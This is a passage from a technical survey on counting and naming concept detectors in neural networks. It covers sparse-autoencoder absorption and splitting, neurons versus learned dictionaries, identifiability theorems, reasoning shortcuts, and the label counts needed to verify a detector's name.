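√(90 · 3²) + √(10 · 5²) = 44.3 with absorption

The ordinary penalty was lower with absorption (320 against 340), but this sum is lower with separate latents. The factor ρ² widens the difference, because separate latents are at right angles, while the absorbing latent points partly in the direction of the one it takes over from.

Jin and colleagues call this a theoretical guarantee, but the sum starts to rise only once the narrow latent has taken over a certain share of the broad one's signal. That share is about a tenth at the median values they measured, and the condition held for 88.1 percent of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked. They also warn that the penalty may suppress different concepts that happen to have similar directions.

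Each kind of autoencoder was trained five times on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. OrtSAE, another method in the comparison, penalises similar directions without using the activations over a batch.

| Autoencoder | Absorption | Latents needed per first letter | Similarity to the nearest latent | Fidelity to the model's output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
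| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

The first column measures how often a broad latent fails to activate when a narrower one does. C2R reduces these failures by two thirds and Matryoshka by four fifths. Jin and colleagues prefer C2R because it reconstructs the activations better, but the two methods' fidelity scores in the table differ by only 0.003. Matryoshka therefore seems the better choice for anyone mainly concerned with these failures.

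The second column measures splitting by the number of latents needed to recognise words that start with a given letter. That number is close to 1 for every method, and the differences between methods are no larger than the ± 0.07 that Jin and colleagues give for Batch TopK. These tests are therefore weak evidence that any method reduces splitting. The letters of the alphabet are also an unusual kind of concept, and a concept like "mathematics" might split much more.

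The third column shows the largest change. With C2R, the average latent is far less similar to its nearest neighbour, as expected, since ρ² is part of what C2R minimises. This means fewer directions are near copies, but latents for algebra and geometry can be at right angles and still be fragments of "mathematics". None of the columns measures how many different concepts the dictionary contains, so it remains unclear whether the freed latents represent new concepts or finer versions of old ones.

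*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) keeps both broad and narrow latents and builds the relation between them into the dictionary. Each narrow latent has a broader parent and can activate only when that parent does. This rules out absorption between the two, because the latent for "short" can't replace the one for "starts with S" if it needs that latent to be active. As in a Matryoshka autoencoder, the broader levels also have to reconstruct the input on their own. During training, the method moves dead latents to parents that leave more error to correct.

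Earlier work looked for such families after training by treating one latent as the parent of another if it was active whenever the other was. Cao and colleagues show that this rule can wrongly link unrelated concepts. They found a latent for times and days, such as "weekdays" and "morning", that was also weakly active on every token that activated a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat". They therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept, which excludes this pair.

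On GPT-2 small, with 24,000 latents, the tree did about as well as Matryoshka on splitting and absorption and had many more pairs that passed both tests. Latents with the same parent were active together less than 3 percent of the time, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign of diversity. This rules out exact copies among siblings, since copies would always be active together, but it doesn't rule out fragments of a split concept. If a punctuation concept split into a comma latent and a full-stop latent, the two would not be active together either, because a token can't be both. The tree records splitting more than it prevents it, which helps with counting because one can count a parent and its children as one concept or as several, and report which. The main drawback is a high number of dead latents.

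To find the latents worth keeping, Martin-Linares and Ling train a Matryoshka autoencoder and score the latents in its smallest dictionary by how strongly they influence the language model's next-word prediction. They keep the smallest set that accounts for 90 percent of the total score, freeze the encoder weights of that set, and retrain everything else. After seven rounds with about 65,000 latents, the last two sets had 197 latents in common. This suggests that a fairly small set of broad latents has much of the influence on the output, while most of the rest add detail. The 197 latents are not a count of the layer's concepts, because candidates came only from the smallest dictionary and frozen weights made a latent more likely to be selected again.

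### Directions for reading and writing in image networks

Image models offer a more direct check, because their concept masks allow researchers to apply Network Dissection to directions that they learned without labels. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* does this without trying to reconstruct activations. It groups them into clusters, and each cluster has a detector:

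y_i = σ(w_i · x − b_i)

Here x contains the activations at one position in the image, and y_i measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly that position belongs to cluster i. The researcher chooses the number of clusters.

The training loss includes a sparsity term that favours assigning each position to few clusters. The method rescales the memberships at each position so that they add up to 1, then penalises their entropy, which is 0 when one cluster has all the membership. This penalises exact copies, because two detectors that respond equally to the same dog each get a membership of one half, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. But if one detector responds only to dogs' heads and another only to their bodies, the entropy is 0 at every position, and Network Dissection may still label both "dog". Other terms penalise clusters that are nearly empty or that contain almost everything.

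The weights w_i are a decoding direction, which reads whether the concept is present. The method also estimates an encoding direction s_i, along which the network writes the concept. These can differ. Suppose a layer has two units, and that the network writes "sky" by raising both, along (1, 1), while an unrelated signal such as brightness affects only the second unit. The best way to read "sky" is then to look only at the first unit, with the direction (1, 0), because this ignores brightness. But someone who wants to add sky to the representation has to change both units. The method estimates the encoding direction from how the activations vary with the detector's reading:

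s_i = cov(x, z_i) / var(z_i), where z_i = w_i · x

Another term in the loss links the detectors' uncertainty about an activation to the network's uncertainty about its prediction. This makes the search favour concepts that influence the output.

Having both directions helps distinguish kinds of redundancy. If two detectors are labelled "sky", researchers can move the activations along each encoding direction separately and compare how the class probabilities change. If the effects differ, the detectors are not functionally redundant, despite their shared label. If the effects match, the detectors are more likely to be real duplicates, but only testing them together can show whether one can replace the other.

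The method often scored much better on interpretability than principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation, two standard ways of finding directions without labels. However, the scores are based on Broden-style labels, and the paper acknowledges that gaps in these labels may make the scores unfair to methods that learn without them.

### Neurons or dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated concepts. In 2026 several groups questioned this view. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons of neurons with sparse autoencoders should have used the neurons' own activations instead of the MLP's output, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons together.

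The team tested this on grammar. Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". For each component of the model they estimated its effect on the choice of verb, kept the ones with the largest effects and set all the others to their average activation. They then measured how much of the model's preference survived:

faithfulness = (m(kept) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

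Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one, and "none" means that every component is set to its average. Switching from MLP outputs to neurons made the necessary set about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating effects, neurons did as well as sparse autoencoders, and about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness.

This is good evidence that neurons can explain a behaviour about as compactly as latents can, at least for a simple task. The choice is only between singular and plural, so if it takes about 200 neurons, many of them probably carry overlapping information and would get similar labels. Some may instead handle particular verbs or sentence structures.

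Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* makes the broader claim that most neurons in modern networks are understandable as they are. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata adds that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job. Even so, they differ sharply from the 2023 results of Bricken and colleagues, in whose model the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

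According to Cammarata, many neurons look mixed because they started with one meaning and spread to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars.

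This last observation matters for the question of duplicates because the splitting happened without an autoencoder. If "car" were the only label, the specific car neurons would count as duplicates, so using neurons instead of an autoencoder doesn't solve the labelling problem. But the sparsity penalty can't explain how the neurons divided up the cars.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also describes neurons as sparse and predictable. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the paper's sparsity figures all come from one model, where keeping only the most active 7.8 percent of a group of neurons raised the prediction loss by 2.9 percent. Allowing the same increase in loss in 23 open models, inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In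 the Gemma 3 family, for example, the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number of neurons needed still grows, and is about twenty times as high in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. The explanation of a single prediction can therefore get longer even if each neuron is easy to describe.

Two studies from Anthropic's fellows programme look at how neurons affect the output. The first, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled. A neuron can still respond to unrelated inputs on different occasions. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. This neuron would count as polysemantic if labelled by its inputs, even though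 the label "John" covers its output in both cases.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This is equally consistent with functional redundancy, where several neurons back one another up, and with each neuron contributing a different part of the answer.

The case for dictionaries rests partly on an argument by Bricken and colleagues that training favours mixed neurons even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each with a different correct next word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it is on for A and B, the model always guesses between two words,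 for a lower loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Bricken and colleagues also forced neurons to be sparse during training, and the neurons were still mixed. The argument is sound for a network that is short of neurons. Cammarata's figures suggest that large modern networks are not, or that the inputs that share a neuron are usually related.

Dictionaries can also find a concept that exists only as a combination of neurons, which inspecting single neurons will miss. But Martin-Linares and Ling report that when labelled examples are available, simple classifiers trained on raw activations often match or beat sparse autoencoders. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled text.

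Neurons seem a better starting point than latents for counting detectors, because the network fixes the number of neurons, while anyone can double the number of latents by changing a setting or training a second set from another seed. A latent is worth adding to the count if it recurs across seeds, doesn't appear in a randomised copy of the network, and detects something better than any single neuron does.

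## What theory says can be learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder can find a latent that responds to rocking chairs even if nobody has labelled a chair. To call it a rocking-chair detector, someone has to link it to those words and then check the name on other images. These three tasks need different data. Finding the latent requires recorded activations and an assumption about how the network arranges its features. Naming it requires some link between inputs and words, such as masks, captions or a person who looks at the images. Verifying the name requires labelled inputs that weren't used to choose it, and a rare concept can require a very large number of them.

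Network Dissection combines these tasks. It takes the units as given, names each one after the concept with which it has the highest IoU, and uses that same IoU as the test of whether the name is good enough.

Searching for a concept's detectors and searching for a detector's name can also give different answers. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* gives an example with three latents that are active on every tiger, one of which is also active on cars. Someone looking for tiger detectors would find all three, but someone naming the one that is also active on cars would call it "tiger or car".

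### More directions than units

A layer of n units has room for at most n directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, directions overlap slightly, so a layer can hold more of them. The smallest example in the survey by Shi and colleagues stores two features in one unit. Each feature is present in a fraction p of the inputs, independently of the other. The first raises the unit's output by 1 and the second lowers it by 1:

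h = f₁ − f₂

A detector that is on when h exceeds 0.5 never gives a false alarm for the first feature, and misses it only when the second is also present. A detector that is on when h is below −0.5 does equally well for the second feature. Each detector catches 99 percent of cases if p is 0.01, but only half if p is 0.5. The threshold is also essential, because without it the best linear estimate of either feature explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are.

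Two units can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. But when all three features are equally active, they cancel out and the units output zero. The units also output zero when no feature is present, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer can grow exponentially with the number of units. The number of features active at once is a tighter constraint. Let d be the number of features and k the largest number active on one input. A layer needs roughly k² log d units for one fixed linear map to read every feature to within a set error. A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each input can work with about k log(d/k) units. For the linear map, increasing d from a thousand to a million doubles the required width, while doubling k quadruples it.

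A suitably arranged layer can therefore store more directions than it has units, but a trained network may store fewer than these results allow. Units that respond to several features are weak evidence of superposition, because they also appear in networks with enough dimensions to give every feature its own direction.

Groups of latents raise the limit further. *A Geometric View* treats a group as a detector that is on when all its members are active. With 256 latents, single latents and pairs give 256 + 32,640 = 32,896 possible detectors. But the inputs that activate a whole group of ReLU latents form a convex region, so everything between two such inputs also activates the group. If labradors lie in the middle of the other dogs in activation space, no group can detect all the other dogs without also detecting the labradors.

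### When unlabelled data determine the directions

A layer's activations may not be enough to identify the directions it holds. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for data generated from independent factors. For any such set of factors, infinitely many other sets, whose factors each mix all the original ones, could have produced the same data.

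A simple case is an object's size s and brightness b, if both follow the same bell curve centred on zero and are independent. Rotating the axes gives two new factors:

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

These follow the same bell curve and are also independent, so no number of unlabelled images can show that s and b are the right pair.

The proof assumes only that the factors are independent, so its conclusion can be avoided by assuming something more. Sparse autoencoders also assume sparsity. If size and brightness were both usually zero, most of the non-zero points would lie on one of the two original axes. After the rotation, each of those points would need two non-zero values, so the original axes give the sparser description. Data collected under different conditions can also help. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) notes that recovering every factor this way usually takes about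 as many datasets as there are factors, and shows that recovering only the concepts people want can take far fewer.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give conditions under which a sparse dictionary is unique. They assume that a model's activations are an exact sum of M feature directions, of which at most K are active on any input:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + … + z_M(x)a_M

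The directions must also satisfy

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of weights v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where A contains the directions and γ is a positive constant. This guarantees that different sets of active features produce different activations. It also excludes duplicate directions, because adding one copy and subtracting the other would give zero. Finally, every combination of K features must occur, with strengths that vary freely.

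Under these conditions, no other dictionary of the same size reproduces the activations exactly with K features per input. No dictionary of any size can do so with fewer than K, and a smaller dictionary needs at least 2K features per input. But larger dictionaries that use K or more features per input may still differ. This is a serious gap because nobody knows M or K for a real network, and researchers usually choose large dictionaries.

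An ideal dictionary would count exact copies of a unit once, without any labels. If two units always output the same value, their activations vary only along the direction (1, 1), so one dictionary direction is enough for both.

Real networks don't meet all the conditions. Trained dictionaries leave some reconstruction error. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten features from a thousand, and many of these combinations are impossible, such as those with "labrador" but not "dog". Some features may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues cite work on language models that represent days and months as circles in a plane.

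Other proofs depend on similar assumptions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows the number of features to be unknown and identifies the smallest set that explains the data, but it requires at least as many data points as features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that the features are independent and equally sparse. Even with these assumptions, ordinary autoencoders recover the true features only if strict sparsity conditions hold, according to Shi and colleagues.

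Peng and colleagues also prove a result for dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. Such a dictionary still recovers feature i if

p_i ≥ C · T(m)

Here p_i is how often the feature is active, T(m) is the total frequency of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. The proof requires, among other things, that the dictionary uses the right number of features per input and that no feature always accompanies another. Because C is unknown, we can't use the formula to calculate how many latents to trust, but it predicts that common features should reappear in larger dictionaries.

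The team tested this on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70 percent of the directions in a 4,096-direction dictionary had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 directions. Dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26 to 59 percent of their directions, compared with at most 15 percent for principal component analysis. Paulo and Belrose found that most latents in a large dictionary don't recur with another seed. These results can both hold if common features are stable and the many rare ones are not, and Peng and colleagues did find that common features were more likely to persist.

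### Why the best dictionary may split a hierarchy

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the splitting and absorption described in the previous section would occur even if training found the best possible dictionary. The proof covers dictionaries that minimise reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activation, with no restriction on the encoder.

Take two latents, "dog" and "labrador", where the second is active only when the first is. Let θ be the angle between their directions, and z̄ the activation of "labrador" minus its average. A necessary condition for an optimal dictionary is that −cos θ lies within the range of

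z̄ / |min z̄|

over the inputs where "dog" is off. On those inputs "labrador" is also off, so z̄ is always at its minimum and the ratio is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means that the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate latents for a broad concept and a narrower one that never occurs without it. Splitting and absorption both get around this by turning the hierarchy into categories that exclude one another. Independent sparse features satisfy the condition at any angle, because each takes its full range of values while the other is off.

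Splitting can also continue for as long as the dictionary grows. As with the comma latent in the previous section, one latent that points at an input incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two that add up to it. With unlimited latents, the best dictionary can therefore have one latent for every ray of data, meaning a set of inputs that all lie in the same direction from a central point. More varied data have more rays, so this objective does not imply a fixed number of detectors for a given network.

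Dorrell checked the condition on an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small. Among about 14 million pairs of latents, none violated it on the kind of text used in training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. This suggests that real autoencoders come close to the theory on familiar data, although passing the test doesn't prove that a dictionary is optimal.

By contrast, Peng and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large dictionary recovers both parent and child features, at least for families with one parent and two children. The results differ because Dorrell's objective penalises total activation, whereas Peng and colleagues limit how many latents can be active and impose no penalty within that limit. They also assume that the strengths of parent and child vary separately, so one direction can't reproduce every combination.

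Their experiments support this explanation. A latent for terms starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many latents per input as the largest. The number of detectors in a dictionary therefore depends on the sparsity rule as well as the network.

### Right answers from the wrong concepts

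A dictionary that recovers the right directions still returns them in an arbitrary order and without names. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) show in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* why labels for the network's task are not enough to establish what each direction means. They study models in which a neural network predicts concepts and a fixed set of logical rules derives an answer from them. The models are trained only on the answers. A reasoning shortcut is a solution that gets every answer right with the wrong concepts.

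In their example, the network sees three bits and the rules compute whether the number of ones is odd. If the network reports the first two bits the wrong way round, as 0 for 1 and 1 for 0, the answer is still always correct. In the notation of *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), a relabelling α of the concepts c is a shortcut if it leaves the output β unchanged:

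β(α(c)) = β(c)

Four of the eight combinations of bits give each answer. The network can map each combination to any of the four with the same answer, so there are 4⁴ · 4⁴ possible mappings, of which one is correct. Marconato and colleagues' formulas give these totals:

| Training signal | Mappings that fit perfectly |
| --- | --- |
| Answers only | 65,536 |
| Answers and reconstruction of the input | 576 |
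| Answers and concept labels for 6 of the 8 combinations | 16 |
| Answers, reconstruction and concept labels for 4 combinations | 4 |
| Answers, reconstruction and concept labels for 6 combinations | 1 |

The last three rows assume that the labelled combinations are split equally between the two answers. Reconstruction helps because it forces different inputs to have different concepts, but it can't determine which concept is which. The amount of concept supervision needed grows in proportion to the number of combinations, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million. This is a pessimistic case, because the network can treat every combination separately. A network that had to process each bit on its own would have far fewer shortcuts.

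*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to models that also learn the final step from concepts to answers. In one example, a model has to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs never have an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can get every training pair right by labelling each digit 1 if odd and 0 if even, then subtracting the second label from the first, but this fails on the missing pairs. Common remedies often failed in the paper's experiments.

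These models' concepts are named before training starts. An output named "pedestrian" keeps that name even if it learns to respond to red lights, which can happen because a car has to stop for both. Network Dissection assigns names after training by comparing activations with masks, which provide the concept supervision these models lack. It therefore wouldn't label a red-light detector "pedestrian" merely because red lights and pedestrians have the same effect on the car.

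Shortcuts still matter for detectors that researchers name after training. A network trained only to decide when a car should stop may develop one unit for both pedestrians and red lights, and more labels of the same kind need not separate them. Researchers also can't name a unit from its effect on the output alone, because separate units for pedestrians and red lights could both promote braking. Useful detectors can still emerge from task labels alone, as Bau and colleagues' airplane detector did, but the task didn't guarantee that it would.

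Once the right latents are known, naming them can take few labelled examples. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) predicts each concept's value from a weighted sum of all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and then matches the concept to the latent with the largest weight. In the simplest version of the paper's theorem, going from 1,000 latents to a million requires only about 65 percent more labelled examples for the same error (at a 5 percent risk of failure).

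The theorem assumes that each concept already corresponds to one latent, and that the correlation between any two latents is below about 0.07. A dictionary with many near duplicates would violate the correlation limit. If two latents are perfectly correlated, no number of labels can show which one matches the concept.

### How many labels it takes to check a detector

Suppose a unit has the name of a concept that appears in one image out of 1,000, and that the unit is on for 5 percent of images. Its precision is the share of those images that really show the concept, and its recall is now a share of images instead of pixels. To estimate either to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of a larger error, it is enough to have

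n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

relevant images. If ε and δ are both 0.05, n is ln(40)/0.005, or 738.

Measuring recall requires images that show the concept, and finding 738 of them in a random collection means labelling about 738,000 images. Measuring precision requires images that activate the unit, which the network can pick out without labels. Running about 14,760 images through it gives 738 activations, and only those need labels. When the concept is this rare, checking recall takes a thousand times as many labels as checking precision.

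The formula covers the worst case. If recall is around 0.9, the usual normal approximation requires only 139 images of the concept, but finding them still means checking about 139,000 images. Searching the web for the concept takes much less work, and Dalal and colleagues tested their labels this way. However, this measures recall on the images a search engine returns, which may be clearer or more typical than those the network normally receives.

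Precision is worth checking even when recall is high. In a simulation in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), a unit with the frequencies above has 90 percent recall but only 1.8 percent precision.

### Guarantees for a chosen label

The calculation above applies to a name chosen in advance. Network Dissection picks the best of many names, so a high score by chance is more likely. Yan and colleagues treat naming as machine learning in reverse, because it is a search for a label that fits a unit rather than a model that fits the labels. Both kinds of search can overfit a small dataset.

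They solve this by dividing the permitted risk δ among all the concepts on the list. For Broden's 1,197 concepts, the required number of relevant images rises from 738 to 2,156. For a list of two million it is 3,640, so the requirement grows much more slowly than the list. With that many images, there is a 95 percent probability that every measured score is within 0.05 of its true value and that the chosen label's true score is at most 0.10 below the best on the list.

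Yan and colleagues' guarantee of faithfulness means only that a unit's label scores nearly as well as any other label on the list. If the list has no good name for the unit, a poor label can meet the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

The guarantee is also weak near Network Dissection's cut-off, because an error of 0.05 is larger than the cut-off of 0.04. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 53,900 images in which the unit is on or the concept is present. Yan and colleagues treat each image as one independent observation, but Network Dissection counts pixels, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

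How much data a score needs to become reliable depends on the measure. In the simulations, recall needed far more data than precision or IoU when the concept was rare. Accuracy needed the least, but that is a poor reason to choose it, because a unit that never turns on is 99.9 percent accurate for a concept that appears in one image out of 1,000.

Yan and colleagues also test whether a unit would keep its label if the images changed. They randomly resample the original dataset 100 times, allowing repeats, and name the unit on each new dataset. They then collect the most frequent names until these account for at least 95 of the 100 results. If the right name is missing from that set, it was chosen in at most five runs, which is unlikely if each run usually finds it. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more stable names than CLIP-Dissect, which sometimes gave abstract words such as "fostering".

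The guarantee for these sets is less secure than the first guarantee. The theorem and its proof give different formulas for the probability that the set includes the right name. The argument also assumes that the 100 runs are independent tests, but they all draw on the same images, so an unrepresentative dataset can skew every run.

The theorem also requires the right name to beat every other name by a fixed margin, which synonyms can't do. If "sofa" and "couch" fit a unit equally well, the results will probably split between them and the set will contain both. This could help with counting duplicates, because two near copies that get different single labels may still get the same set of names.
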